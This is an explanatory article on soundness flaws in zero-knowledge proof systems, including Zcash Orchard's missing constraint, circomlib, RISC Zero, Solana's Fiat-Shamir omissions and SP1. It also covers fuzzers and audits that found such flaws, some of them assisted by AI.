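zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), a review of the repaired code, gives the most convincing explanation for the oversight, although the explanation is about the Halo 2 library in general. Halo 2 lays out a circuit as a table, and the constraints apply to the table's cells. A programmer who passes a value to a *gadget*, a reusable piece of circuit, only supplies a number for the prover's software to use when it fills in the cells. Unless the gadget also constrains the cell, a dishonest prover can put a different value there. A missing constraint is easy to overlook in the source code because the right variable still appears in the right place.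 Someone reading the multiplication code line by line would have seen g_d enter the loop.

Tests didn't reveal the missing constraint because honest software always writes the value it received, so every test payment multiplied the right point. The weakened zero test likewise gave the right answer on every honest run.

zkSecurity found the same trap in another gadget, which multiplies a fixed base point. The gadget takes the multiplier as a value but never binds it to the digits that the circuit uses. In a demonstration, the firm's consultants passed a single multiplier to two multiplications, and the circuit accepted 5 times one point and 11 times the other. Orchard is unaffected, since it only needs proof that the prover knows some multiplier. Even so, the relevant line of Orchard's code reads as if it guaranteed more.

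Reviewers of the faulty loop also had to consider its point-addition formulas, which are fast but fail when the two points are equal or opposite. *Audits and Historical Issues* lists this first among five recurring kinds of problem in audits of such code. OSV considers the formulas safe in this loop, so a reviewer could have studied them carefully, correctly judged them safe, and still missed the unlinked base point.

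Machine-checked proofs about Orchard also existed already. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, by a developer who goes by oxarbitrage, describes six collections of Lean proofs. One establishes that double-and-add gives the correct multiple of the base point. The flaw didn't contradict this theorem, because the loop correctly multiplied whatever point it contained. Another theorem is that two notes with the same nullifier have the same commitment if both nullifiers were computed with the same nk. oxarbitrage presents this as a formal proof of double-spend prevention. However, double spending requires the reverse, one note with two nullifiers, and the flaw made that possible by letting nk vary.

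### Discovery and repair in four days

In April 2026 Shielded Labs, an organisation that Zooko Wilcox co-founded to support Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws before attackers found them. On 28 May the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8, and Hornby used it in a targeted review of the Orchard circuit. He found the missing constraint the next day. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026), Wilcox, McGee and Hornby report that Hornby then used the model to help write a complete exploit, which created unlimited counterfeit money on a local test network.

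BlockSec says that earlier reviews of the same circuit with older models missed the bug, and concludes that neither human experts nor AI would have been enough alone. One case is weak evidence for this. Hornby had a newer model, but he had also built his own software and prompts around it and had chosen to concentrate on this circuit. Any of these could explain why he found the bug.

Hornby reported the flaw to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) shortly before midnight on 29 May. On the evening of 1 June, US time, developers blocked all Orchard transactions with a *soft fork*, a tightening of the rules that older software can still follow. ZODL's founder, Josh Swihart, quoted in The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*, said this reduced the risk without revealing the full problem. A corrected circuit would have shown attackers where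 to look. About a day later, a *hard fork*, a rule change that requires everyone to update their software, installed the corrected circuit and reopened Orchard.

Shielded Labs published its account on 4 June, after the repair. Zcash's currency, ZEC, fell 31% in 24 hours to $409.64 (The Block, *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*, 2026) and more than 40% over two days (The Block, *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs*, 2026). Nobody could use the flaw any longer, so investors must have had other worries. Some participants in the Zcash forum asked who would compensate them if counterfeit coins already existed. Another, replying to Wilcox and colleagues, didn't believe there were any and attributed the fall to the prospect of further bugs, which AI now makes easier to find.

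### What turnstile accounting can catch

Nobody can tell from the blockchain alone whether anyone used the flaw. The proofs hide the base point and the rest of the witness, and a nullifier from a false nk looks the same as one from the correct nk. Investigators could search for suspicious patterns, such as money that seems to multiply and then flow back together, but according to OSV this would be inconclusive because ordinary private payments vary so much. In 2010, a flaw in Bitcoin's software allowed the creation of 184 billion false bitcoins. The Block notes that Bitcoin's transactions were public, so the forgery was discovered immediately and the blockchain's history could be rolled back.

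As with the 2018 flaw, the only public check is turnstile accounting. Amounts are visible when money enters or leaves Orchard, so the network can keep a running balance and reject any withdrawal that would make that balance negative.

Suppose honest users have put 100 coins into the pool and a forger creates 30 more. The notes inside add up to 130, but the public balance is still 100. If the forger withdraws the 30 false coins, the balance drops to 70 and nothing looks wrong. The honest users still have notes for 100 coins, but the turnstile blocks withdrawals after they have taken out 70, so those who waited longest lose the remaining 30.

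The supply outside the pool therefore never exceeds what it should be. OSV states that the turnstile "confirmed the total supply remained intact", but this only means that withdrawals never exceeded deposits. BlockSec points out that a forger could have withdrawn small amounts for years without reaching the limit. Lost keys weaken the check further. If the owners of 30 honest coins have lost their keys, everyone else can withdraw in full without exposing the forgery.

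The turnstile imposes no limit inside the pool. A forger could have paid other Orchard users with counterfeit notes, and they would have had no way to tell. The turnstile would also not have detected theft, because a stolen note adds nothing to the total. The owner would eventually notice, but might assume someone had stolen the spending key. OSV suggests that an attacker might have preferred theft for this reason.

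### The argument that nobody used it

Wilcox and colleagues consider past counterfeiting unlikely. They argue that many of the world's best cryptographers had overlooked the flaw for years, and that Hornby found it by deliberately looking for this kind of error with the newest tools. The flaw was fixed quickly after he found it, which left attackers very little time. They believe few people had both the skill and the opportunity to exploit it.

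The older models' failure to find the flaw supports Wilcox and colleagues, since it suggests that the flaw was hard to find with the tools available before late May. But auditors would have reported the flaw if they had found it, and a forger would have kept quiet, so years without a report are weaker evidence than they seem that nobody found it. The quick repair matters only for the last few days of a four-year exposure. Wilcox and colleagues also describe Hornby's tools as available only to well-meaning researchers, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 the day before he found the flaw. One forum reply said it was lucky that Hornby found it before a North Korean hacker using the same model did.

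In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that there was no way to know whether anyone had stolen money, and he called this fragility the fundamental problem with blockchains. A commenter objected that the difficulty is specific to Zcash, and the Bitcoin case shows that it doesn't affect every blockchain. Another commenter expected a planned upgrade to prove that nobody had used the flaw.

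Wilcox and colleagues had encouraged that hope. They told users not to rely on anyone's assessment, including their own, and proposed moving all coins from Orchard through a turnstile into a new pool. They wrote that this would "prove the non-existence of counterfeit Zcash in the Orchard pool". The example with 130 coins shows why it can't quite do that. An attempt to withdraw too much would prove forgery, but without one, forgery can't be ruled out while coins remain inside.

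### The follow-up audit and its Lean proof

On 8 June two zkSecurity consultants began a one-week audit of the repaired code for the Tachyon Foundation, which supports Zcash's development. They found nothing that endangered Orchard as deployed. Their most serious finding, of medium severity, concerned the circuit for Sinsemilla, a hash function that Orchard uses. The circuit leaves one coordinate of the output unconstrained when the message is empty, but Orchard never hashes an empty message. zkSecurity's own AI scanner flagged both the Sinsemilla fault and the one in the fixed-base multiplication.

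Another finding affected wallets rather than the circuit. The software for approving a payment had no function to check that the encrypted message to the recipient matched the approved note. If it didn't match, the recipient might never be able to find or spend the money. At the client's request, the consultants did not review parts of the library that Orchard doesn't use. One of these, the circuit for the SHA-256 hash function, has serious soundness problems that were already known.

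Much of the work went into formalising the whole Orchard circuit in Lean. The consultants rewrote the circuit in Clean, the firm's framework for such proofs, and proved it sound and complete. The soundness proof covers every possible witness, including dishonest ones. The proofs have no missing steps and depend on one unproved assumption, the number of points on the curve Pallas. That assumption is unlikely to be wrong, since Zcash's developers have confirmed the number with separate software, according to oxarbitrage.

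zkSecurity states two limits. Nothing mechanical connects the Lean circuit to the Rust code that Zcash runs. The consultants translated the code by hand with AI assistance, and they acknowledge that they could have formalised a different circuit by accident. This matters for a flaw like Orchard's. If a translator had read the old code the way its programmers intended it, the Lean version would have tied the base point to g_d, and the proof would have succeeded.

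The other limit is that no person wrote or reviewed some of the specifications for the circuit's smaller parts, although the consultants reviewed and helped write the one for the complete circuit. With the Sinsemilla fault, for example, the empty message blocked the soundness proof, so the language models that translated the circuit produced a version that accepts only messages with at least one piece. The proof then succeeded, but the fault no longer appeared in the Lean version.

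Despite both limits, zkSecurity believes its process would very probably have exposed any soundness gap in the circuit as a whole. When it published the report on 14 July, it was working on a version that a machine could check against the real constraints, with a careful review of the specifications at each level.

A separate search for bugs with Anthropic's model Mythos found nothing serious, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic's Mythos AI finds no serious bugs in Zcash after forgery fix*. This is only modestly reassuring, because the older models had missed the flaw in Orchard.

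### The replacement pool

Zcash opened the new pool, Ironwood, on 28 July 2026. It uses the repaired Orchard circuit with minor modifications (The Block, *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the development group Project Tachyon had announced that it was close to a proof ruling out undetectable counterfeiting, and said that AI had cut such work from years to weeks. ZEC rose more than 12% that day, to above $500.

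When Ironwood opened, Sean Bowe, one of the four people who had known about the 2018 flaw before its repair, announced that the developers had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from Ironwood. His claim was stronger than zkSecurity's two weeks earlier, when the firm was still trying to connect its Lean circuit to the running code.

Orchard now allows only withdrawals, and the turnstile counts each note as it leaves. This closes one gap in the turnstile's protection, because nobody can use counterfeit notes to pay other people inside the pool any more. The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation* quotes Bowe's explanation that the design bounds the circulating supply.

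Wilcox later described Ironwood's purpose more modestly than he had in June. MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports his argument that Ironwood is mainly meant to let users verify the current supply for themselves, rather than to prove whether anyone had counterfeited coins in Orchard. As someone objected on the forum, a forger who moved quickly could still take counterfeit coins into the new pool before honest users moved their real ones, and the turnstile would then block the honest users who came late.

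The upgrade didn't move anyone's coins, as ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* explains, and owners can leave them in Orchard indefinitely. On the day Ironwood opened, The Block counted 40,207 ZEC in the new pool and about 3.6 million still in Orchard, worth roughly $1.7 billion at that day's price.

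## Languages and compilers that lose constraints

Orchard's circuit wrote a value into a cell without constraining it. An earlier case of the same mistake came to light in 2019, in the MiMC hash function circuit in circomlib, a library of ready-made circuits for the language Circom. Zokyo's *MiMC Hash* credits Kobi Gurkan with identifying it. zkSecurity writes that the bug could have let an attacker drain Tornado Cash, which relied on the circuit.

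Tornado Cash records its deposits in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes the deposits in pairs, turning each pair into one short fingerprint, and keeps hashing the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. To withdraw money, a user proves that they know a deposit from which these steps lead to the root. The MiMC circuit, which did the hashing, computed the right fingerprint, but no constraint linked the fingerprint to the data. A dishonest prover could therefore have started from a deposit that nobody had made and still arrived at the root.

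The fault was a single wrong operator. In Circom, `<--` computes a value, `===` adds a constraint, and `<==` does both. The library's author wrote a plain `=`, an easy mistake because that is all a programmer needs in most other languages. According to Trail of Bits' *It pays to be Circomspect* (2022), the Circom compiler of the time treated `=` as `<--`, so the line compiled without the constraint and the mistake was hard to see. Today's compiler stops with an error.

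### One program, two products

Circom still has the `<--` operator because programmers need it. The best way to compute something is often a poor way to check it, and division is a good example. The prover's software can divide 6 by 2 in the usual way. Repeating the division algorithm inside a circuit would take many constraints, so the circuit accepts a quotient and a remainder from the prover and only checks them:

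> numerator = quotient · divisor + remainder
>
> remainder < divisor

If a division circuit doesn't require the remainder to be smaller than the divisor, the prover could claim that 6 divided by 2 is 1 with remainder 4, since 1 · 2 + 4 is also 6. Veridise's *RISC Zero’s ZK-VM security* reports that the company's auditors found this requirement missing from the division circuit of the zkVM RISC Zero.

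A source program therefore has to produce both a *witness generator*, which the prover runs to compute all the values in the witness, and a set of constraints. The prover's software converts the constraints into the form its proof system needs and combines them with the witness to make a proof. In Circom, the programmer can write the computation and the check separately, or write one line and let the compiler derive both. If a constraint gets lost, the witness generator still computes the same values, so ordinary tests pass, as they did with the weakened zero test.

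### Where the survey found the errors

In their survey, Chaliasos and colleagues classified 95 of the 99 circuit vulnerabilities as under-constrained. They also sorted all 99 by cause:

| Cause | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Program logic wrongly translated into constraints | 34 |
| No constraint on an input, sometimes because the author expected another part of the system to check it | 25 |
| A value assigned but not constrained, as in circomlib | 14 |
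| Reuse of a circuit outside the conditions it was written for | 9 |
| Arithmetic that unexpectedly wraps around in the finite field | 8 |
| Other causes | 9 |

Few of these bugs take deep knowledge of cryptography to understand. zkSecurity's consultants often find simple bugs in complicated code, and the firm suspects that developers worry most about the difficult parts and overlook the rest. It also blames a lack of basic tools that catch simple errors without raising many false alarms.

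The survey lists only six vulnerabilities in compilers and related software. Three produced wrong constraints and three produced wrong witnesses. All six came from public bug trackers rather than the 107 audit reports that the researchers read, so the low number may only mean that auditors rarely looked at compilers.

Later work supports this reading. Hochrainer, Isychev and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzzing Processing Pipelines for Zero-Knowledge Circuits*, found 16 bugs in four toolchains within months, and Watzinger and colleagues found 13 more in 2026. (The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the survey left out bugs with no bearing on security, and the later ones include some plain crashes.)

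Tools for finding faults in the circuits have also improved, though unevenly. In 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues tested six of them on 70 real vulnerabilities. According to Watzinger and colleagues, the test showed that the tools concentrate on Circom and on circuits that allow several outputs for one input. The tools did less well where the constraints disagree with the program. In August 2026, zkSecurity released instructions for AI coding agents to find flaws in Circom code. The agents found up to 66 of 70 known bugs when they saw only the vulnerable circuits, and up to 40 of 56 when they had to search the full code, according to results linked from zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*. These bugs were already public, so the models' training data may have included some of them, and the rate for new bugs could be lower.

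### Testing a compiler without knowing the right answer

A *fuzzer* tests software on large numbers of random inputs. For a compiler, the inputs are random programs, and nobody knows in advance what each one should output. Chaliasos and colleagues gave this as the reason fuzzing often missed soundness bugs.

Circuzz, Hochrainer and colleagues' fuzzer, avoids the difficulty by using *metamorphic testing*. It generates a small program and rewrites it in a way that shouldn't change its meaning, such as by adding 0 to a number or swapping the two sides of an addition. It has 87 rewrite rules and applies up to 64 rewrites to one program. It then runs both versions through the whole toolchain with the same inputs. If the results differ, at least one must be wrong.

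One of the programs for gnark, a Go library for writing circuits, asserted that 1 is less than or equal to 0. gnark correctly produced no witness. Circuzz then replaced the 0 with "0 or 0", which is still 0, and gnark produced a witness. gnark's developers corrected the handling of constants in such comparisons, but Circuzz soon found that the correction failed when the first number was 0. The developers eventually deleted the optimisation that caused the bug.

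In Circom, the fuzzer Circuzz used the field's prime as a constant. That prime equals 0 in the field, but the compiler did not reduce constants modulo the prime before using them, so one version of an expression gave 0 and an equivalent version gave an enormous number. For Corset, a constraint language used by the blockchain Linea, Circuzz also varied the compiler's settings. One program's constraints could be satisfied in one mode but not in another that should only have simplified them. The first repair worked for the reported program but not for similar ones, and the developers had to redo that part of the compiler from scratch.

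Developers fixed 15 of the 16 bugs, including all three in Noir, a language modelled on Rust. Circuzz found four bugs in gnark, even though external auditors had reviewed it eight times in two years.

But Circuzz compares only honest runs. It was the earlier tool that missed all four purely missing constraints in Watzinger and colleagues' comparison.

### Building a witness that must fail

Chaliasos and colleagues suggested that fuzzers might find missing constraints by trying slightly incorrect witnesses. Changing a witness at random doesn't work well, because the change usually violates some other constraint and the toolchain rejects the witness. A random change can also leave the witness valid, for example if the program never uses the altered value.

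*Lie to Me* avoids the second problem, because pairing one run's input with another run's different output always gives a false claim. The zero test from earlier shows why the intermediate values also matter. Modulo 7, an honest run with input 0 gives inv = 0 and out = 1, and one with input 3 gives inv = 5 and out = 0. Suppose a tester pairs input 3 with output 1 on the weakened circuit, whose only constraint is out = 1 − in · inv. If the tester keeps inv = 5 from the run with input 3, the constraint requires out = 0, so the circuit rejects the false claim and the test misses the fault. If the tester uses inv = 0 from the other run, the circuit accepts the false claim.

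Watzinger and colleagues therefore mix the two runs in several ways. Some mixtures switch from one run to the other at the first value that may differ, some switch a little later, and others choose between the runs at random. The two runs also differ in only one use of one input, which leaves fewer unrelated constraints for the false witness to violate.

The seven bugs that affected soundness were spread over all four toolchains:

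| Toolchain | Fault | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circom | The prover flips a sign when it converts the constraints | Fixed |
| Corset | The compiler discards some complex constraints | Not fixed |
| Corset | Constraints are missing after a return statement | Fixed |
| gnark | A library routine for multiplying curve points leaves helper values unconstrained | Fixed |
| Noir | The prover's software loses constraints when it converts large ones | Fixed, with a $70,000 bounty |
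| Noir | A flag that marks a special curve point is independent of the point's coordinates | Fixed |
| Noir | The compiler removes type conversions that it should keep | Fixed |

Corset's developers gave the unfixed bug low priority because production systems don't use the affected format. The other six bugs caused crashes or made a toolchain reject valid work, and developers have fixed four of them.

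The flag in Noir marks the *point at infinity*, which acts as zero when curve points are added. One test program returned 123 if a calculation gave this point and 42 otherwise. The false witness combined the coordinates of an ordinary point with the flag and the output 123 from a run that gave the point at infinity, and Noir accepted it. A mixture reveals this bug only if its coordinates and flag come from different runs.

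The last bug in the table shows a weakness of the method. Noir's compiler removed the type conversions before the prover computed a witness, so both supposedly honest runs already followed the wrong program, and combining them could not reveal the departure from the source code. Watzinger and colleagues first noticed the bug through a crash. When they looked for it again, their method found it in two of ten campaigns, and Circuzz found it in all ten.

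Neither fuzzer is meant to catch errors like the one in circomlib. Watzinger and colleagues leave out Circom's `<--` operator on purpose, because a compiler that adds no constraint for it is doing what the programmer asked.

### One circuit for every program

zkVMs remove this responsibility from the programmer. A developer writes ordinary code, usually in Rust, and a standard compiler turns it into processor instructions, typically for the RISC-V design. One fixed circuit then checks that the machine carried out each instruction correctly. Application developers write no constraints and so can't forget any, but a constraint missing from the shared circuit affects everyone.

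RISC Zero had such a fault in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. Its processor keeps numbers in registers, and many instructions read two registers and write the result to a third. According to OSV's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025), a missing constraint allowed a dishonest prover to treat the values in the two input registers as the same. The remainder of 7 divided by 5 could therefore come out as 0, because an altered prover divided 7 by 7 instead.

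Christoph Hochrainer found the bug on 15 May 2025, according to Tkachov's *Circuit Breaker*, written for HackenProof, the platform that ran RISC Zero's bounty programme. Arguzz, the fuzzer he had developed with colleagues, puts several equivalent calculations into one program, which reports success only if they all agree. If an altered prover makes the program report a disagreement and the verifier still accepts the proof, a constraint must be missing. Hochrainer and colleagues also had to switch off some of the prover's own safety checks, as a dishonest prover could, because those checks would have stopped the altered run.

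Tkachov writes that a prover could have obtained any remainder, even 50,000, but the published demonstration shows only 0. zkSecurity describes the flaw in similarly broad terms, as a way to forge anything read from memory. However, it places the fix in version 3.0.5, while the advisory lists 2.1.0, so its description may not be reliable on this point.

RISC Zero paid Hochrainer $50,000 and changed 43 files across two code repositories, but the public advisory of 20 June 2025 rated the flaw's severity at only 2.7 ("Low"). GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), as updated that November, states that RISC Zero itself had rated it "Critical". A user who ignored low-scoring advisories would have kept running a verifier that accepted false results.

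The circuit had also received unusually thorough review. Six Veridise analysts spent 16 weeks on RISC Zero's zkVM and found three critical missing constraints. Veridise then used its tool Picus to prove that a large part of the new RISC-V circuit allowed only one output for each input. In March 2025, less than two months before Hochrainer's discovery, Veridise wrote that RISC Zero could prove its security rather than just claim it.

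That work was still unfinished. Picus has no model of memory, so Veridise treated every value read from memory as an input. RISC Zero stores its registers in memory, so a proof with that assumption can show that the circuit calculates correctly with the two numbers it receives without showing that they came from the right registers. This may be why the analysis missed the fault, although neither company has said so.

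### Switching off a verifier

Many of RISC Zero's verifiers run as contracts on a blockchain, where nobody can edit the code. RISC Zero's *On-Chain Verifier Upgrade and Deprecation* describes how the company prepared for a faulty verifier. The company places a second contract in front of each verifier, which passes proofs on until someone activates its *emergency stop*. After that, it permanently rejects every request. RISC Zero can trigger the stop. The contract also shuts down if it receives a proof that demonstrates a critical flaw in the proof system, which can be a false proof that the verifier accepts.

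Another contract, the router, sends each proof to the verifier for its version. RISC Zero can add versions only after a delay, which gives applications time to object, and it can never replace a version it has removed.

When the advisory appeared, RISC Zero had already stopped the affected verifiers. Applications that used its router didn't have to do anything, because the router already offered version 2.1. Some developers prefer to call a verifier directly so that no outsider can shut it down. They had to replace the faulty verifier themselves.

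The stop also makes the verifier reject honest proofs for that version, and it can't show whether any proof accepted earlier was false. Still, RISC Zero was in a better position than Tornado Cash, whose contracts nobody can change.

RISC Zero needed the mechanism again within weeks. In August 2025 it announced that signed division, which handles negative numbers, allowed two results for some inputs, and that the result of dividing by zero was under-constrained. GCVE's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) credits Picus with the discovery and reports that the company had already stopped the affected verifiers. OSV's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.0 as affected, so the release that fixed Hochrainer's bug still contained this one. Arguzz had produced false results for division instructions while exposing the first bug, but had not reported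 the second.

### How much a clean campaign is worth

Arguzz found 11 bugs in RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. It found none in the other three zkVMs, SP1, OpenVM and Pico. In 2026 zkSecurity tested these three with its own fuzzer, zkvmBlast, and found seven bugs.

zkvmBlast runs the same program on several zkVMs and on Spike, a simulator of a correct RISC-V processor, and reports any disagreement. Three of the bugs made valid programs impossible to prove. RISC-V has a register that always holds 0, for example, and a processor should simply discard anything written to it. SP1 and Pico couldn't prove programs that wrote a nonzero result there. (Ethereum's developers want to rely on zkVM proofs for entire blocks, and a valid block that nobody could prove might then halt the network.)

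In the other four cases, the zkVM ran a program differently from the specification, but a later stage caught the error. One of these faults affected all three systems, which kept running after jumping to an invalid address when they should have stopped. OpenVM produced a proof and reported that it was complete, and only the verifier rejected it.

None of the seven bugs led to a false pass. zkSecurity also looked for false passes by altering the provers of SP1, OpenVM and RISC Zero, much as Arguzz does, but didn't try this on Pico. It reproduced the known RISC Zero bug, which confirmed that the method could detect a soundness bug, but reported no new ones. Tampering with a program's execution is unlikely to reveal mistakes in the verifier program, such as those in SP1's.

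Some of the seven bugs may not have existed when Arguzz ran, since zkSecurity tested newer versions. But in July 2026 zkSecurity announced that a different method, its AI auditor, had found a critical flaw in OpenVM, one of the three systems. OpenVM accepted a value from the prover without a necessary check, so a dishonest prover could make any false equation between pairings, the central operation in Groth16's verification, pass as true.

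Watzinger and colleagues searched again for bugs they already knew existed, which shows more directly what a fuzzer can miss. One of ten week-long campaigns found Corset's missing constraints after return statements, and it took six and a half days. One crash in Noir occurs only if a program uses the number 2¹²⁸ within a particular kind of expression. Neither their method nor Circuzz found it again in ten campaigns each. A developer who ran either tool for a week and saw no errors could easily have concluded that these bugs did not exist.

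The number of bugs found is also a poor guide to how many remain. The researchers usually stopped testing a toolchain once they found a bug and resumed after the repair, so slow repairs meant less testing. Most of the bugs Circuzz found were in the early stages of the toolchains, but Hochrainer and colleagues ran the slow proving stages less often, and auditors had already examined those stages more closely. The test programs were also small, with one or two inputs in *Lie to Me*, so they would miss bugs that appear only in larger programs.

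Only a proof could rule out further bugs, but in 2024 Hochrainer and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove a whole toolchain correct. They compared the task with CompCert, a verified C compiler of about 15,000 lines of code, which took six person-years and 100,000 lines of specifications. AI has since greatly reduced the effort such work takes, as zkSecurity's Lean version of the Orchard circuit showed, and an Ethereum Foundation project aims to have zkVMs free of bugs by 2027. To exclude faults like the one in Noir that earned a $70,000 bounty, the proofs would have to cover the prover's software as well as the circuit.

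## Errors in the verifier program: Solana and SP1

The program that checks a proof can also be wrong. If it omits a step, a dishonest prover may get a false claim accepted even if the circuit has all its constraints and nobody kept the setup's secrets. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such omissions in the software of Solana, a large public blockchain, and in SP1, a zkVM made by the company Succinct.

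### The Fiat-Shamir transform

Many proof systems began as exchanges between a prover and a verifier. The prover commits to some values, the verifier asks a random question about them, and the prover answers. The prover can't tailor the values to the question because it commits to them first.

A verifier can check two values claimed by the prover at once by picking a random number w and checking a single total, the first value plus w times the second. It uses the commitments to work out what the total should be. For example, if the correct values are 2 and 3, working modulo 7, but the prover claims 1 and 5, the totals agree only if 1 + 5w = 2 + 3w. Of the numbers from 0 to 6, only w = 4 satisfies this. As with the secret point in a trusted setup, the prover must not have w beforehand, or it could choose false values that pass the check.

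Thousands of computers have to check each proof on a blockchain, some of them much later, so a live conversation with the prover is impractical. The *Fiat-Shamir transform* replaces each random question with a hash of the conversation so far, called the transcript. The prover computes the hash while making the proof, and the verifier recomputes it. If the transcript includes the claimed values, changing them changes w unpredictably. If the code leaves them out, w stays at 4 whatever the prover claims, so the prover can choose the values after learning w.

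As with a missing constraint, honest runs don't reveal the omission, because correct values satisfy the equation for every w. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) announced a family of these errors, which the firm called Frozen Heart, in seven projects, including snarkjs and gnark. Some of the errors came from a mistake in the paper that introduced the proof system Bulletproofs. Trail of Bits thought that published test data from correct implementations could almost eliminate the problem, because a faulty hash would give different numbers, but it doubted that anyone would produce such data for every system.

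### Two bugs in Solana's proof program

Solana's confidential transfers encrypt balances and amounts with a variant of the ElGamal scheme. This lets the network add and subtract encrypted numbers, so it can update a balance without decrypting it. But the network can't check directly whether the sender has enough money. The sender therefore attaches proofs, and the ZK ElGamal Proof Program, part of Solana's own software, verifies them.

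On 16 April 2025 a researcher known as LonelySloth reported that the program accepted forged proofs, and supplied a demonstration. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, the hash omitted "some algebraic components" of the proof. A skilled attacker could have created unlimited confidential tokens or withdrawn them from any account. An earlier audit of the program had missed the problem. The next day, 17 April, engineers began sending a patch privately to the operators of the network's computers. About five hours later they found a similar fault elsewhere in the code that needed a second patch. Three security firms reviewed the patches. The engineers announced the repair on 18 April, after a large majority of the network had installed it.

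Less than two months later, on 10 June, a researcher at zkSecurity reported another omission, which he had found in his own time, outside any audit. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* traces it to the proof about transfer fees.

A token's issuer can charge a percentage fee on each transfer, up to a maximum. With a rate of 1% and a maximum of 2, a transfer of 50 costs 1, because the program rounds up, and a transfer of 300 costs 2. The verifier has to confirm that the encrypted fee is either the rounded percentage or the maximum without learning which, since that would reveal something about the amount transferred.

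The sender does this with two proofs, one for each rule, and the protocol allows one of them to be fake. Anyone who knows the verifier's question beforehand can fake a proof, so the sender picks the question for the fake one. But the two questions must add up to a random number from the hash. If the sender picks 3 and the hash gives 5, the question for the other proof is 2, and the sender has to answer it honestly.

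To save time, Solana's program combined the resulting equations into one, using a second number, w, from the hash, much as in the example with 1 and 5. The hash that produced w did not include the question the sender had picked. A dishonest sender could therefore learn w first and then pick a question that made the combined equation hold for any fee. zkSecurity called this question the "Phantom Challenge". The question is easy to overlook because in most protocols of this type the verifier supplies the questions, and they don't need to be hashed again. One line of code fixed the error.

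A false fee could have destroyed a recipient's tokens or created new ones for the authority that collects fees. zkSecurity considers any such attack detectable because the recipient and the authority can both decrypt the amounts. That is better than Zcash's position, but it depends on one of them checking the amounts and reporting the problem. There is no known exploit of either bug.

The engineers had a patch for the second bug but didn't rely on it. The Solana Foundation's June *Post Mortem* (2025) explains that this was the second report of its kind and that they wanted more auditing first. They switched off confidential transfers on 11 June and the whole proof program on 19 June. This had little effect on users. Several large stablecoins had set up confidential transfers, but none had opened them to customers, and no significant money was moving through them.

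A public audit contest on Code4rena from 21 August to 23 September produced no findings of high or medium severity, according to Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025). Two consultants from zkSecurity then spent four weeks on the code and found no serious vulnerability. They questioned the practice of combining equations using numbers from a hash, which had already caused two bugs and brought "debatable speed gains". They also warned that the proof functions are insecure on their own, because the checks are spread over three pieces of software. A developer who reused only one piece could build a verifier that omits part of the claim from its hash. Confidential transfers returned on 17 June 2026, as Solana Compass' *Confidential Transfers Return to Solana Mainnet After Year-Long Security Pause* reports.

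### Six more systems with incomplete hashes

OtterSec, one of the firms that had reviewed Solana's April patches, later found the same type of error in six other proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64 (*Unfaithful Claims*, 2026). In Jolt, Nexus and Ceno, the hash omitted intermediate values that the prover supplies. In the other three, it omitted public data, such as the program's inputs and outputs, so a prover could change the claim itself after seeing the questions. Each repair took one or two lines of code. Four teams fixed the error within a week of the report, while Ceno's team took about four months.

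OtterSec gives several reasons why the error is so common. Academic papers usually describe the conversation and leave the hashing to programmers. In a system built from many modules, each module's programmer may assume that another module has already hashed a value. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are tempted to skip values that seem harmless. Random fuzzing rarely catches the error.

One precaution is to have the verifier read all the prover's messages from a single stream that hashes each value automatically. Binius64 was largely built this way, but its verifier received the public inputs separately and did not add them to the hash.

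### A proof that another proof was checked

A long program's execution is too long to prove all at once, so SP1 splits it into *shards* and proves each one separately. It then uses *recursive verification*, in which a circuit performs the verifier's checks on the shard proofs and the prover makes a new proof that the checks succeeded. Repeating this step leaves one short proof, which SP1 can convert to a Groth16 or PLONK proof that a blockchain can verify cheaply.

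SP1's verifier therefore exists both as an ordinary program, called the native verifier, and as a circuit. Someone who sees only the final proof relies on the circuit. If the circuit lacks one of the native verifier's checks, the final proof may be valid even though it rests on a proof that the native verifier would have rejected.

LambdaClass, 3MI Labs and Aligned together found a fault of this type in version 3 of SP1. Exploiting it required two flaws. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes the first. SP1 created the constraints that tie the published results to the calculation only in a final step, after the main part of a program had finished. If the run stopped before this step, the prover could publish any result. A flag in the proof marks whether the program ran to the end, which should have made this harmless. The second flaw was that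 the first layer of recursion didn't check the flag properly, so a prover could present an unfinished run as a complete one.

The finders produced a valid proof that a correct primality test had found 42 to be prime. Another of their proofs appeared to show that they knew the secret key to the address that received Bitcoin's first block reward. In both cases they changed only the prover, not the program whose run they were proving. Later layers of recursion checked the flag and would have rejected these proofs. But SP1's verification library accepted proofs from any layer, so a dishonest prover could submit one from an earlier layer.

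Guibas writes in *SP1 Security Update* that Succinct had found the flag error independently while preparing version 4. He doesn't count the other flaw as a vulnerability because, with the flag properly checked, only a program that halts itself early can leave its results open. He considers developers responsible for not writing such programs. LambdaClass answers that an early halt could look like a harmless optimisation. Guibas's argument is reasonable for the repaired version, but in version 3 the prover could stop a program even if its developer had made no mistake.

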